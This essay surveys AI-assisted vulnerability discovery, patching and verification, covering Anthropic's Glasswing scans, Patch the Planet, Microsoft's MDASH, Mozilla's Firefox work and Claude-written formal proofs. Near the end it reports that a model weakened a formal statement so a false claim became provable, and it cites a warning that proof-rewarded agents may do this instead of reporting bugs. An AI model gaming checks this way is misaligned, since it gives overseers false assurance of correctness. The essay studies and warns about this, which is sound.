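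Anthropic's count probably misses some patches, because when maintainers fix a flaw without an advisory, the company relies on Claude to spot the change in the project's code. The count may also give the programme too much credit, because it includes patches that land after a report even if the maintainers were already going to write them. It doesn't show how many users have installed the patches or how many of the patches are correct, and the previous section gives reason to doubt that all of them are.

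The dashboard also excludes the companies in Project Glasswing, which found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software in the first month. Anthropic's May update did not give the total number they had fixed.

*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) checks the dashboard against Anthropic's ledger, which lists each finding the company has reported or plans to report. An entry starts as a hash, a code computed from the finding's details. Once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the company hasn't altered them.

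After an update in late August, the ledger had 245 withdrawn entries and only 202 fixed ones. This led Garrity to question Anthropic's claim that 91.4% of reviewed findings were real, but withdrawals are a poor measure of false alarms. Anthropic also marks an entry as withdrawn when someone edits its details, which gives it a new code, or when the project already knew of the flaw. It is harder to excuse the dashboard showing 421 patched flaws when the ledger showed 202.

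Garrity's point about severity has better support. Among findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Anthropic's own figures from May also support it, since reviewers confirmed the high or critical rating for 62% of the 1,752 findings they had checked. An inflated rating can put a minor flaw ahead of a worse one in a maintainer's queue. Garrity also found 18 flaws that projects had patched before Anthropic reported them, and expects more as findings wait. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, so it benefits when other people's data looks unreliable, but readers can check these comparisons against Anthropic's pages.

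Anthropic lowered its totals for reported and acknowledged findings between October and November, mainly because it discovered that many of the reported findings duplicated its other findings. Some maintainers had therefore probably assessed the same flaw twice.

### Sending the fix with the report

Patch the Planet is meant to take over some of the repair work as well as the checking. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* describes engineers who look for flaws with OpenAI's models, then write fixes and propose them to the project's maintainers. In the first week they opened 64 pull requests, and maintainers merged 37. Many of the changes added tests, scanning tools or features that maintainers had wanted for some time, so the 58% merge rate is not a repair rate for vulnerabilities.

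The programme's running count is closer to Anthropic's. Trail of Bits lists 2,036 potential bugs reported in 70 codebases. Maintainers have merged fixes for 466, or 23%, and another 213 fixes are awaiting a decision. The other 1,357 have no fix yet. The total includes reports closed during triage, so the rate for genuine flaws is probably somewhat higher. A few projects account for much of the total. Most of the entries near the top of the public list concern Scapy, a Python tool for working with network traffic, and many describe inputs that make it stop reading.

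In November 2026 GitHub and its parent company, Microsoft, published results from a smaller trial, in which they turned thousands of raw findings into 99 private reports for six projects (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*). A Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), describes the process. Microsoft's scanner, covered in the next section, produced the findings, and GitHub's security team removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then confirmed each remaining flaw by hand and worked out a specific repair before contacting the maintainers. The manual checks took about two days per project.

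By 15 November, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws and released 14 of the fixes. Microsoft announced a new version of its security model along with the results, so it had a reason to present the trial favourably.

Microsoft had used the same scanner on the Linux kernel. *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Zhang, 2026) counts 38 merged fixes from 59 reports.

| Programme | Reports | Projects | Reports fixed |
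|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's open-source scans | 5,087 | 680 | 629 (12%) |
| Patch the Planet | 2,036 | 70 | 466 (23%) |
| GitHub and Microsoft pilot | 99 | 6 | 55 (56%) |
| Microsoft's Linux kernel work | 59 | 1 | 38 (64%) |

Maintainers were four or five times as likely to act when they received fewer, better reports with a fix attached, but differences between the projects may explain part of that gap. Maintainers apply to join Patch the Planet, so they want the help and have probably set aside some time for it. The six projects in the pilot were already receiving support from GitHub's Secure Open Source Fund. Anthropic chose many of its 680 projects itself, and some may have nobody available to answer.

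How quickly flaws get fixed depends a lot on the maintainers. When Trail of Bits privately reported a group of flaws in aiohttp, a Python networking library in Patch the Planet, the maintainers wrote and merged all eight fixes themselves within hours. Attaching patches to the report could hardly have made that faster.

The Linux result is some evidence for the method, since the kernel did not have to sign up for a pilot. However, companies pay many kernel developers, and few other projects have as many experienced reviewers.

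The number of reports per project doesn't explain Anthropic's low rate. Anthropic averages between seven and eight reports per project, compared with 29 for Patch the Planet and 16 or 17 in the pilot. Some projects do have heavier loads than the average suggests. LibreOffice, FreeRDP and wolfSSL together account for 37 of the roughly 95 CVE records public on Anthropic's dashboard in early November. Projects may also be handling reports from several programmes at once.

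I suspect the choice of projects accounts for a large part of the difference, but these totals aren't enough to confirm it. Anthropic could help by publishing separate patch rates for the findings that outside firms reviewed and those it sent directly. A better test would be to send reports with and without patches to the same projects, choosing at random which reports include one.

### What maintainers have to judge

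How much an attached patch helps depends on which part of the work takes maintainers the most time, and they disagree about that. A Netty maintainer in the GitHub pilot told the companies that the bottleneck was no longer finding flaws but repairing them. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a different problem at curl, the download tool Stenberg leads. Assessing a report there takes hours to days, and the better reports take longer because nobody can dismiss them at a glance. Once the team has confirmed a flaw, fixing it is usually quick. Reports rarely include a patch, and at curl one would save only the quicker part of the work.

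Much of the assessment consists of deciding whether a bug is a vulnerability. The overflow in the `greet` program from the first section is just a bug if people only run the program on their own computers and type in their own names, because they can attack only themselves. It becomes a serious vulnerability if a website passes visitors' names to the program. A model that reads only `greet` can't tell how the program is used. Stenberg finds AI very good at spotting bugs but still weak at judging this kind of context, so a polished and technically accurate report can be wrong about whether a bug is a vulnerability.

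Written guidance helps models judge which candidate vulnerabilities are real and how serious they are. Trail of Bits found that models rated everything critical when nobody had told them what a project considered serious. The security documentation of PyCA, a group of Python cryptography projects, sharply reduced false positives. Removing duplicates is easier, and even simple AI tools do it well when they compare the affected lines of code.

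*Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (Valsorda, 2026) draws the more radical conclusion that vulnerability reports no longer deserve special treatment. Valsorda, who used to lead the Go language's security team, long taught new members that they owed every security researcher a prompt answer, because the researcher was offering rare insight and keeping it secret until a fix was ready. Now that maintainers and attackers can run the same models, Valsorda thinks both the insight and the secrecy are worth less. The scarce skill is telling which findings are real, and an outsider can't help with that unless the maintainer already trusts their judgement.

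If Valsorda is right, Patch the Planet may be valuable less for its patches than for the trust its engineers build by working alongside a project. But the argument about secrecy goes too far for small projects. Without a published report, an attacker may still be able to find the same flaw, but would have to choose that project, run the model and sort through the false alarms.

### Refusals and requests to slow down

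Neil (2026), who maintains an open-source project, closed three AI-made pull requests without comment because they fixed typos and improved nothing of substance. Neil thought accepting them would encourage more people to collect contributor credits by asking an AI for small changes. Neil suspects a similar motive behind some AI-written security reports, since people who find flaws are usually credited in the CVE notice. The project now declines to issue notices for some low-severity flaws.

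Other maintainers have raised their standards without refusing AI work. At curl, Stenberg entered a batch of reports as separate issues over several days to ease the team's load. Each issue starts in an "assess" state and then receives a severity level, or none if there is no vulnerability. The team now gives no severity to some far-fetched problems that it would once have rated low. Adventures in Nodeland, a maintainer's newsletter, describes using an agent to argue with reports and repeatedly challenging the agent's conclusions. The maintainer pays much more attention once it is clear that they are dealing with a person.

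The quality of reports has changed quickly, so a rule that made sense a year ago may already be out of date. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) described maintainers complaining in March 2026 about floods of vague reports from autonomous agents. Curl had ended its cash rewards for vulnerability reports on 1 February after a long run of invented flaws. By April, Stenberg said that such reports had stopped and that good ones, almost all made with AI, were arriving in growing numbers. The increase in good reports gave the team more real work.

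This also explains why some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down, saying they needed more time to design patches. The disclosure period starts when a report arrives, so 20 reports sent on the same day are all due on the same day. Anthropic's move to 30- and 45-day windows in January will make those deadlines harder to manage. Holding reports back is also risky, because maintainers don't know about the flaws and someone else may find them. Sending the most serious reports first and spacing out the rest would limit both problems, provided the severity ratings are reliable.

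*AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports a Linux Foundation survey of 234 open-source contributors and maintainers. Respondents estimated that about a quarter of incoming pull requests were low quality or AI-generated. In projects with more than 50 contributors, the estimate was close to a third, and maintainers ranked burnout above code quality as their main worry. The question grouped low-quality and AI-generated work together, so the estimates include good AI-written patches. They are also based on respondents' impressions and cover all kinds of code changes, most of which have nothing to do with security.

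About a third of the projects had a formal policy that allowed AI-assisted contributions, and one in ten banned them. Bans are hard to enforce because about one in five contributors never mention that they used AI. They mainly keep out people who are honest about using AI, along with services such as Google's CodeMender that check a project's rules before sending anything. Most policies that allow AI require contributors to disclose its use and review their own work. Three in four maintainers use AI to help vet contributions, usually to summarise a change or look for errors in its logic.

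Platforms and sponsors offer maintainers some help. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (2026) lists tools that let maintainers temporarily restrict what some users can do in a project. GitHub's fund is also adding $5.5 million in cloud credits, money and training, according to ITPro's *Big tech is clamping down on open source ‘AI slop’ reports*. In the same article, Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux kernel developer, warned that grants alone would not solve the problem and argued that projects need active help sorting reports.

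### Companies repairing their own code

Companies report fixing vulnerabilities much faster than open-source maintainers do. In May, Anthropic released Claude Security, which scans a customer's code and proposes fixes. Anthropic said customers had used it to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks, or about 100 a day. Between May and November, open-source maintainers patched about three a day of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had reported to them.

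Anthropic attributes much of the difference to ownership. A company's developers can change their own code as soon as they agree on a fix, while an outside report has to go through a volunteer and coordinated disclosure. A company that runs its software as an online service can also install the fix itself without waiting for users to do it.

The comparison is still rough. Anthropic didn't say how many flaws the tool had reported, so nobody can calculate a repair rate from the 2,100. It also didn't say how serious the flaws were or whether anyone outside the companies had checked the patches. Customers who pay for a scanner have presumably decided to act on its results, much as the projects in Patch the Planet have.

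Firefox is open source but has paid developers. While testing Claude Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities for a single version of the browser. That suggests staff and control over the code matter more for getting vulnerabilities fixed than whether the code is public.

### Fixes that stop short of the user

Even a merged fix may not be in the version people download. Developers usually make changes on a project's main branch, where they prepare the next major version, while users run an older release. Suppose most users have version 2.1 of `greet` and the maintainer adds the missing length check to the main branch, which will become version 3.0. Everyone who downloads the latest release still gets the flaw until the maintainer backports the change (copies it to the older line) and publishes version 2.2.

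Roi Nisimi, a researcher at the security vendor Orca Security, looks for projects that forgot to backport security fixes, or copy them to older versions. Nisimi says in an interview, *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026), that the maintainers usually knew they were fixing a vulnerability and that the change often cites its security advisory number. Attackers can search the public history for the same clues. Small teams tend to backport by hand and forget, or they set up a label that should trigger backporting and then never use it.

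Nisimi reports thousands of results but doesn't say how many of them maintainers had confirmed, and Orca sells products for finding such weaknesses. The problem still affects how to read Anthropic's dashboard. Anthropic describes its 629 patches in one place as fixes that maintainers have created and released, and in its glossary as patches that have "landed". If some have landed only on a main branch, users of the current release are still exposed. The GitHub pilot counts merged and released fixes separately, and only 14 of its 55 fixes had reached a release.

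Fixes take even longer to reach users when software contains other software. A flaw in an image library may also affect a document viewer built on the library and a company's application built on the viewer. Six authors writing for the Association for Computing Machinery warn that each needs its own update and release, one after another, according to *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026).

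Users then have to install the fix. Log4Shell, a flaw in the Java logging library Log4j, became public in December 2021 and received worldwide attention. Yet Orca Security found in 2026 that 46% of organisations were still exposed to it, based on data from 1,079 organisations in the United States and Europe (Williams, 2026, *Orca Security flags AI secrets & supply chain gaps*). A large company may count as exposed because of one forgotten copy, so the figure doesn't mean that nearly half of all Log4j installations are vulnerable.

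In another Linux Foundation survey, of 308 people who work on security, the most common reason given for delaying fixes was the risk of breaking something (28%), followed by lack of time (22%). OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026) is a guest article about the results by the chief executive of ActiveState, one of the survey's sponsors. It also reports that 83% worried about the work caused by a high volume of updates, while 44% felt prepared for it. Among teams with a dedicated security group or role for AI threats, 43% fixed most new alerts right away, compared with 23% of other teams. This difference may arise because better-funded companies can afford both the role and the quick repairs.

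Faster patching by AI will mean more updates, so fear of breakage could become a bigger obstacle to installing them. Projects can reduce that fear by keeping their interfaces stable. Curl does this so that users can always move to the newest version without changing their own programs. A patch that closes a flaw but changes normal behaviour, the most common error in Team Atlanta's review, gives users a reason to postpone the next update.

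Installing every update immediately is also risky. In 2025 and 2026, attackers slipped malicious code into new versions of popular packages, and the organisations that updated first were the most exposed. Datadog's *State of DevSecOps* finds that half of organisations use some third-party libraries within a day of release. Waiting a few days gives others time to notice a malicious version, but attackers can use the same days to study a genuine fix. Users could delay routine updates and install security fixes immediately, but they can't tell the two apart when maintainers fix flaws without publishing an advisory.

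## Checking code before it is released

A flaw that developers catch before release needs no advisory, backport or update from users. AI models now help developers catch flaws by reviewing each proposed change and scanning the whole codebase before a release. Since autumn 2026, the models have also written large numbers of mathematical proofs that a finished program cannot fail in certain ways.

| | Change review | Release scan | Machine-checked proof |
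|---|---|---|---|
| What the model gets | The change, the code around it, notes on the project | The whole codebase, its history, a build it can run | The compiled program, a stated property, a model of the machine |
| Rights it needs | Read the code, post a comment | Read the code, build and run copies in isolation | Read the code, run a proof checker |
| Time and cost | A few dollars or less, within the wait for human review | Days or weeks of computing, plus people to check the results | Weeks for a large batch |
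| Can it stop a release? | It usually only advises, but some teams let it block a change | Yes, once people confirm a serious flaw | Only if the team requires a proof |
| Who decides? | The maintainer of that code | Security engineers, then the code's owner | Software checks the proof, people judge the property |

None of the three needs permission to change the real code. Read-only access limits the harm if hostile text in the code misleads the model, but the model may still approve a change it should have flagged.

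### Reviewing each change to Linux

Linux developers propose changes to the kernel by email, and other developers reply with comments. Since March 2026 an AI system called Sashiko has read every change sent to the main mailing list and several others. *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)* (Gushchin, 2026) describes a review in several stages, which make the model look at each change from different angles, roughly as a group of human reviewers would. Short notes on each part of the kernel explain ideas that are hard to get from the code alone. Gushchin thinks long documentation might make the reviews worse.

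At launch, Sashiko published its reviews on a website and could not hold up a change. Gushchin planned to email reviews for the parts of the kernel whose maintainers asked for them. Those maintainers could choose whether a review went only to the author of the change, to themselves or to the whole mailing list.

Sashiko used about 1.8 million input tokens and 2,506 output tokens in one published review of a single change, according to Conffab's *Google Engineers Launch “Sashiko” For Agentic AI Code Review* (2026). At an illustrative price of $2 per million input tokens, that review would cost about $3.60. Google pays for the kernel reviews. A company that ran Sashiko on private code would have to pay for its own use of the model and send its code to the model's provider.

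When kernel developers repair a bug, they add a "Fixes:" label naming the earlier change that introduced it. To measure recall, Gushchin took 1,000 recent bugs with this label and checked whether Sashiko could find them. It found 53%, up from just over 30% a couple of months before. Better models and better instructions both contributed to the improvement.

Gushchin points out that human reviewers had missed all 1,000 bugs. This follows from how the bugs were chosen, because a bug that reviewers catch never enters the kernel or needs a "Fixes:" label. The test therefore can't show whether Sashiko is better than a human reviewer. It estimates the share of missed bugs that Sashiko would have caught, and more than half is a good result for a second reviewer. Many of the bugs are not vulnerabilities. They include build failures and slow code, and Gushchin thinks nobody could spot some of these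 by reading the code.

False alarms are harder to measure, because someone can call a warning false only if they know the change is sound. Gushchin asked other developers to help compile a set of changes known to be free of bugs. A news report, *Sashiko*, quotes the developers' estimate, based on a limited number of manual checks, that false positives are "well within 20 percent range" and that most of them are debatable. Gushchin says Sashiko is rarely completely wrong but sometimes raises too many trivial points.

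Fort's test of small models, described earlier, suggests one way to do better. Fort gave each model a faulty function and its repaired version, so any report of the old flaw in the repaired version was a false alarm. The kernel's history contains thousands of such pairs.

AISLE, Fort's company, also reviews changes before they enter a project. Fort wrote in April 2026 that its analyser ran on pull requests to curl and to OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Most of the confirmed flaws AISLE has found were in code already in use. The company does not appear to have published how many of its comments on pull requests led developers to change something, which would be more useful for judging its checks before release.

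### How a small false-alarm rate uses up reviewers

Suppose a model reviews all 5,000 changes a project receives each month, and 50 of them contain a vulnerability. If the model catches 60% of the vulnerable changes and wrongly flags only 4% of the sound ones, it reports 30 real flaws and 198 false alarms, so its precision is 13%. If a person needs half an hour to assess each report, the reports take 114 hours a month, including 99 hours spent on false alarms.

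If the team has only 40 hours, it can check 80 of the 228 reports. If it picks them at random, they would contain about 10 or 11 of the real flaws, so the team's recall would be about 21%, compared with 60% for the model. People may also stop reading carefully once they see that six or seven reports in every eight are wrong.

A second model can check the first one's reports. Suppose it removes 90% of the false alarms but also rejects 10% of the real flaws. The table compares results with and without the second check, assuming that each first review costs $2, each second check costs $5 and an hour of a reviewer's time costs $100.

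| | One review | With a second check |
|---|---|---|
| Real flaws reported | 30 | 27 |
| False alarms | 198 | 20 |
| Precision | 13% | 57% |
| Recall | 60% | 54% |
| Hours of human review | 114 | 24 |
| Cost per confirmed flaw | $713 | $500 |

The cost per confirmed flaw is the total spent on models and reviewers, divided by the number of flaws confirmed as real. The second check wrongly discards three real flaws, but the team still gains because it can now read every remaining report and confirm the other 27.

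These numbers also affect whether the check should be able to block a change. If it blocked changes after one review, it would hold up more than six sound changes for every faulty one, and developers would soon demand a way to bypass it. With the second check, most of the blocked changes would be faulty.

A "false-alarm rate" can also be either a percentage of sound changes or a percentage of reports, and customers can learn little from a vendor's figure unless the vendor says which. In the example, the model wrongly flags 4% of sound changes, but 87% of its reports are wrong. The 20% that Sashiko's developers mention seems to be a percentage of its reports, which would make its precision at least 80%.

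Precision also depends on what counts as a correct report. By May, reviewers had checked 1,752 findings for Anthropic that Claude Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. Of these, 90.6% were real flaws, but only 62% were as serious as the model had rated them. The first percentage matters to someone who wants every flaw repaired eventually, and the second to a team deciding whether to delay a release. Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company, reported finding 2,000 bugs with the same model, 400 of them high or critical. Its team considered the model's false positive rate better than that of human testers, but Anthropic's account gives neither rate.

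### Microsoft's scanner for Windows

Microsoft scans its own code with a system codenamed MDASH, short for multi-model agentic scanning harness. Several of its builders came from Team Atlanta. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* describes five stages:

1. Prepare: the system indexes the code, studies past changes and works out where an attacker's input could enter.
2. Scan: specialised agents examine the likely places and write down suspected flaws with their evidence.
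3. Validate: other agents argue for and against each suspicion, mainly over whether an attacker could reach the faulty code.
4. Deduplicate: the system merges reports of the same flaw.
5. Prove: where the type of flaw allows it, an agent builds an input that triggers the flaw and runs it.

MDASH has more than 100 specialised agents and uses several models. Strong models do the hardest reasoning, and cheaper ones handle much of the debate over whether a suspected flaw is real. Microsoft treats a suspicion as more credible if a second model tries and fails to refute it. Its engineers can also add plug-ins with knowledge that a general model lacks, such as the rules for sharing data between parts of Windows.

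One flaw it found was in a Windows service that sets up encrypted connections. The service copied a record byte for byte, including the address of a separate block of memory. Both copies then pointed to the same block, and the service later released that block twice, an error an attacker could use to take control of the service. The scan stage had to connect code from six files to find the flaw, because no single file showed the mistake. The best evidence was elsewhere in the same code, where a programmer had made the copy correctly.

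Microsoft argues that single-model systems miss such flaws. The example is better evidence that an agent needs to compare distant parts of the code, and a single model with a search tool can also do that.

Microsoft credits MDASH with helping its researchers find 16 vulnerabilities, which it presented as part of its security release of 12 May 2026. Four were critical, and attackers could reach most of the 16 over a network without a password. Microsoft says it patched two of the critical flaws, including the double release of memory, in April. Microsoft's later announcement, *Beyond the benchmark*, lists ten more flaws in components such as Hyper-V, which runs virtual machines. Millions of people were already using the flawed software, so the scans protected only later releases.

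### Why tests on past flaws can flatter a scanner

Nobody knows how many flaws remain in Windows, so Microsoft estimated the share that MDASH finds by running it on old versions of two components. It found 27 of the 28 flaws that Microsoft had confirmed over five years in the driver that manages log files, and all seven in the main networking driver.

These tests have the advantage of using real flaws in code that experts had reviewed heavily. But the rate is likely to be lower on new code, for several reasons.

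The list of past flaws includes only those that somebody found, so missing a flaw too subtle for people and existing tools doesn't lower the scanner's score. The models' training data may also have included descriptions of the old flaws. The source code of Windows is private, but Microsoft publishes advisories and outside researchers write detailed analyses of its fixes. Microsoft's engineers also designed the agents by studying past vulnerabilities and their patches. If these 35 flaws were among them, the test partly measured how well the agents detect the examples used to design them.

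For the log driver, Microsoft had also written a plug-in that can build the log files needed to trigger a flaw. The 96% partly reflects expert work on that one component, and MDASH might do worse on a component without such a plug-in. Seven flaws are also a very small sample. A scanner with a true recall of 70% would find all seven about one time in twelve.

Recall also has to be read together with precision, since a scanner that flagged every function would find every past flaw. Microsoft gives no count of false alarms for these two components, but it does for a separate test on a sample driver with 21 planted flaws, which it uses in job interviews. MDASH found all 21 in one run with no false alarms. The driver has never been public, so the models could not have memorised it. But an interview exercise is presumably small and dense with mistakes, while most false alarms come from the large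 amount of ordinary code that has no flaws.

Microsoft warns that the scanner's results on past flaws don't mean it will find future ones at the same rate. It reasonably considers new discoveries better evidence, but a list of them can't show what the scanner missed.

### Where MDASH loses real flaws

Microsoft's analysis of its failures on CyberGym, the benchmark mentioned in the first section, is more informative than the score. An improved version of MDASH caused a crash in 96.5% of the 1,507 tasks. That counts crashes from flaws other than the intended one, and each task comes with a description of the flaw, so it is easier than searching a codebase with no hints. Microsoft then worked out where the system had lost the other 52:

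| Stage | Flaws lost | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Scan | 8 | The agents did not find the intended flaw |
| Validate | 10 | The agents found it, then rejected it as a false alarm |
| Prove | 34 | The agents could not build an input that triggered it |

The ten rejected flaws are real cases of the second check in the invented example. In one case, the first agent correctly flagged a possible flaw in which a program would keep using memory after releasing it, but its report described the risk only as arising "if any destructor or cleanup code" released the memory. The second agent found no definite path to that outcome and dismissed the report. A newer model, GPT-5.5, identified the exact line that released the memory, which gave the second agent a specific claim to check. Asking agents for a specific path through the code can therefore improve both precision and recall.

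The 34 failures at the last stage pose a different problem. A team that accepts only findings with a working input will discard some real flaws because the agent couldn't produce the complicated file format the program expects. If the team also accepts unproven findings, people have to assess them. Newer models solved 19 to 23 of the 52 failed tasks, depending on which models Microsoft used at each stage.

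Microsoft has since made MDASH part of its engineers' daily work. On GitHub, its findings appear as alerts beside the relevant lines of a pull request. In Azure DevOps, Microsoft's system for building software, a finding can stop a build and open a task for the responsible team. A system designed to scan releases can therefore also review individual changes. Microsoft sells these products and has not said how often a finding stops a build by mistake.

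### Mozilla's scan of Firefox

Mozilla had earlier asked GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to read risky code and report problems, but these audits raised too many false alarms to use on a large scale. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, this changed when agents could write and run test cases. An agent that suspects a flaw now has to trigger it in Firefox before reporting it, which filters out most speculation.

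Mozilla built its scanner on its existing fuzzing infrastructure. At first, engineers watched one agent at a time in a terminal and adjusted its instructions. Then they ran many agents at once, each in a temporary virtual machine with one file to examine. The agents wrote their findings to shared storage, and the team removed duplicates, judged severity and assigned repairs. Mozilla found that the process around the model took a lot of adjustment and would not transfer easily to another project, but that replacing the model was simple.

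Firefox's sandbox confines the code that displays web pages. Agents looking for a way out of it needed permission to edit that code in their copy of Firefox, so that they could imitate an attacker who had already taken it over. They were not allowed to change code outside the sandbox, because such an attacker would not control it. Mozilla applies similar rules to human researchers who report flaws for a reward.

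Of the 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview found for Firefox 150, Mozilla rated 180 high, 80 moderate and 11 low. Mozilla gives a high rating to any memory error of a dangerous kind that ordinary browsing could trigger, without checking whether an attacker could use it. Most such flaws would give an attacker control of only a confined part of the browser, and a full attack would usually need to combine several.

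One of the flaws, in code for transforming XML documents, was 20 years old, and another, in the element that labels groups of form fields, was 15 years old. Fuzzers had run on Firefox for years without triggering them. The agents also repeatedly tried to escape the sandbox using a method that human researchers had used before, but failed because Mozilla had since redesigned the code to prevent it. A scan can therefore also provide some evidence that an earlier defence works.

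The repairs took far more people than the scanning. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. The total included the 271, another 41 that outsiders reported, and 111 that Mozilla found in other ways or fixed in other releases. More than 100 people contributed code. A project with three volunteers could run a similar scan but could not respond to the results in the same way. The six-project GitHub pilot tried to address this problem.

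Mozilla has not published how many reports its engineers rejected or how much the computing cost, so outsiders cannot calculate the share of reports that were correct or the cost per confirmed flaw. The fixes are strong evidence that the flaws were real, since Mozilla's own engineers chose to change the code. Mozilla next planned to scan each change as it enters the codebase. This would catch new mistakes before they reached users, and Mozilla expected it to work at least as well as scanning files.

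### Flaws that break an unwritten rule

Requiring a crash keeps false alarms down, but it biases a scanner towards memory errors. Such a scan would miss the flaw in the earlier example, where an online shop shows one customer another's order. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) is about flaws of this kind, where software breaks the implicit rules about how it should work.

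Anthropic compared four ways of using language models to find such bugs and found that the simplest worked best. Microsoft, by contrast, thinks the lasting advantage comes from an elaborate system around the model. They could both be right, because much of MDASH is there to confirm suspected bugs by running the program, which helps less when no general test can recognise the failure.

One scan doesn't find every flaw, even among memory errors. AISLE found more flaws in curl after Mythos had scanned it. A clean result means only that a particular model found nothing with the instructions and budget it was given.

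### Proving that a program cannot crash

Formal verification can offer more than that. It means stating a property of a program in mathematical language and proving that the property holds for every permitted input. The `greet` program shows the difference from testing. Its buffer holds 16 bytes, and copying a name of length *n* writes *n* + 1 bytes, so the copy is safe if

*n* + 1 ≤ 16.

The correct patch rejects every name with *n* ≥ 16. Any name it accepts has *n* ≤ 15, so the program writes at most 16 bytes, and the proof is complete. The faulty patch, with `>` in place of `>=`, accepts a name with *n* = 16. The program would then write 17 bytes, so the proof fails at the length the 40-letter test missed. Testing cannot cover every case as the proof does, because there are about 3 × 10³⁸ different sequences of just 16 bytes.

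Such proofs are very long for real programs. People have traditionally written them with a proof assistant, software that checks every step. The best-known program verified this way is seL4, the core of an operating system, which has about 8,700 lines of C. Experts spent years writing its specification and proof, and few other projects could devote that much expert time.

In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, used Claude to write proofs for 123 open-source libraries in a few weeks. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, and the researchers started from its existing tests. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents the work as a way to obtain guarantees that were previously impractical for most software.

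Each of those tests feeds an input to part of a library and checks that nothing goes wrong. The researchers stated that expectation as a property of the compiled program: for any input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check. Claude wrote the proof, and the core of the Rocq proof assistant checked it. Claude turned 239 tests into proofs, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

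The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026). A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or more than 30 per instruction. Nobody has to read the proofs, because Rocq's core, a comparatively small program, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. It therefore doesn't matter whether a careful expert or an unreliable model wrote the steps. AI suits this task unusually well because the core rejects any wrong proof, so a failed attempt wastes only computing time.

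Claude also found bugs when proofs failed. OpenNET's Russian news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) says Claude found and repaired hundreds that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a common library for reading XML. Where Claude had to change the code first, the proof covers the changed version, so the library's users don't benefit from it until the maintainers accept the change.

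### What the proofs leave out

The 64 MB limit is more than enough for most uses, but some flaws appear only with larger inputs. If a program uses a 32-bit number to count the bytes it has read, the count returns to zero after about 4.3 billion bytes, and the program may then reserve too little memory. A 64 MB input is too small to cause this directly, so the program could satisfy the proved property and still have the flaw. A company that accepts files from strangers could avoid this risk by rejecting any file over the limit.

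The proofs are also limited by the machine they model. It runs one program on a RISC-V processor, with a fixed amount of memory and a simplified version of Linux. The program has a single thread, so it does one thing at a time, and contains all its libraries in one file. The proofs do not cover errors that arise when two threads change the same data, or when a program loads a library as it starts. They also assume the hardware works correctly.

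The proofs cover only what the 239 tests exercise, so they don't show that the 123 libraries are free of bugs. If a library has 50 functions and its tests call ten, the other 40 could contain any bug.

RISC-V processors are also much less common than the x86 chips in most servers and PCs. Because the proofs concern compiled machine code, they don't depend on the compiler being correct, but they apply only to that compiled version. The same library compiled for x86 is a different program and needs its own proof, as does the next release.

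*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a machine-checked proof about a complete 64-bit x86 program running on Linux, from start to finish. Zellic, a security firm, believes it is the first published proof of its kind. The x86 instruction set is harder to describe mathematically than RISC-V, and the proof covers only one program, a much smaller scope than 123 libraries. Zellic and its partner V12 used frontier models with expert guidance and intend to make the method reusable.

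### Judging the property itself

A proof checker can confirm that a statement follows from its assumptions, but it cannot determine whether the statement is worth proving. For example, a model could easily prove that `greet` never writes outside the buffer if the name has fewer than ten letters. The same is true of the unpatched program, because the condition about ten letters excludes every dangerous case, and someone has to notice this.

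*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) collects examples of this from published research. In one, researchers gave a model a deliberately false claim: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The correct answer is 9 × 5 = 45. The model translated the claim into formal language but restricted *x* to natural numbers. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. Tolmach and Klaus warn that an agent rewarded for finishing proofs has a reason to weaken a statement in this way instead of reporting a bug.

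Some agents describe the code in a formal language and then prove things about that description rather than the code itself. The description can be wrong too. When a research team asked Claude to describe how the database etcd keeps its copies in agreement, it returned essentially the textbook algorithm from the original paper. This description passed every check but had little to do with etcd. Nearly all the descriptions that frontier models wrote for the team's benchmark were grammatically valid, but they scored only about 46% on matching the real code.

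A second model is of limited help in judging specifications. In another study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, model judges missed a quarter of the faults in specifications that other models had written. Tolmach and Klaus have an interest in keeping people involved, because they work for Runtime Verification, which sells this kind of expertise. But their examples come from other researchers, and the algebra example is easy to check by hand.

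They still recommend the method for finding bugs, where a flawed formal description does less harm. Boris Cherny, an Anthropic engineer, used a couple of short prompts to have Claude write a formal description of one of the company's products, and got 16 pull requests fixing bugs and timing errors. Each fix can be judged by whether it improves the code, even if nobody has checked the description.

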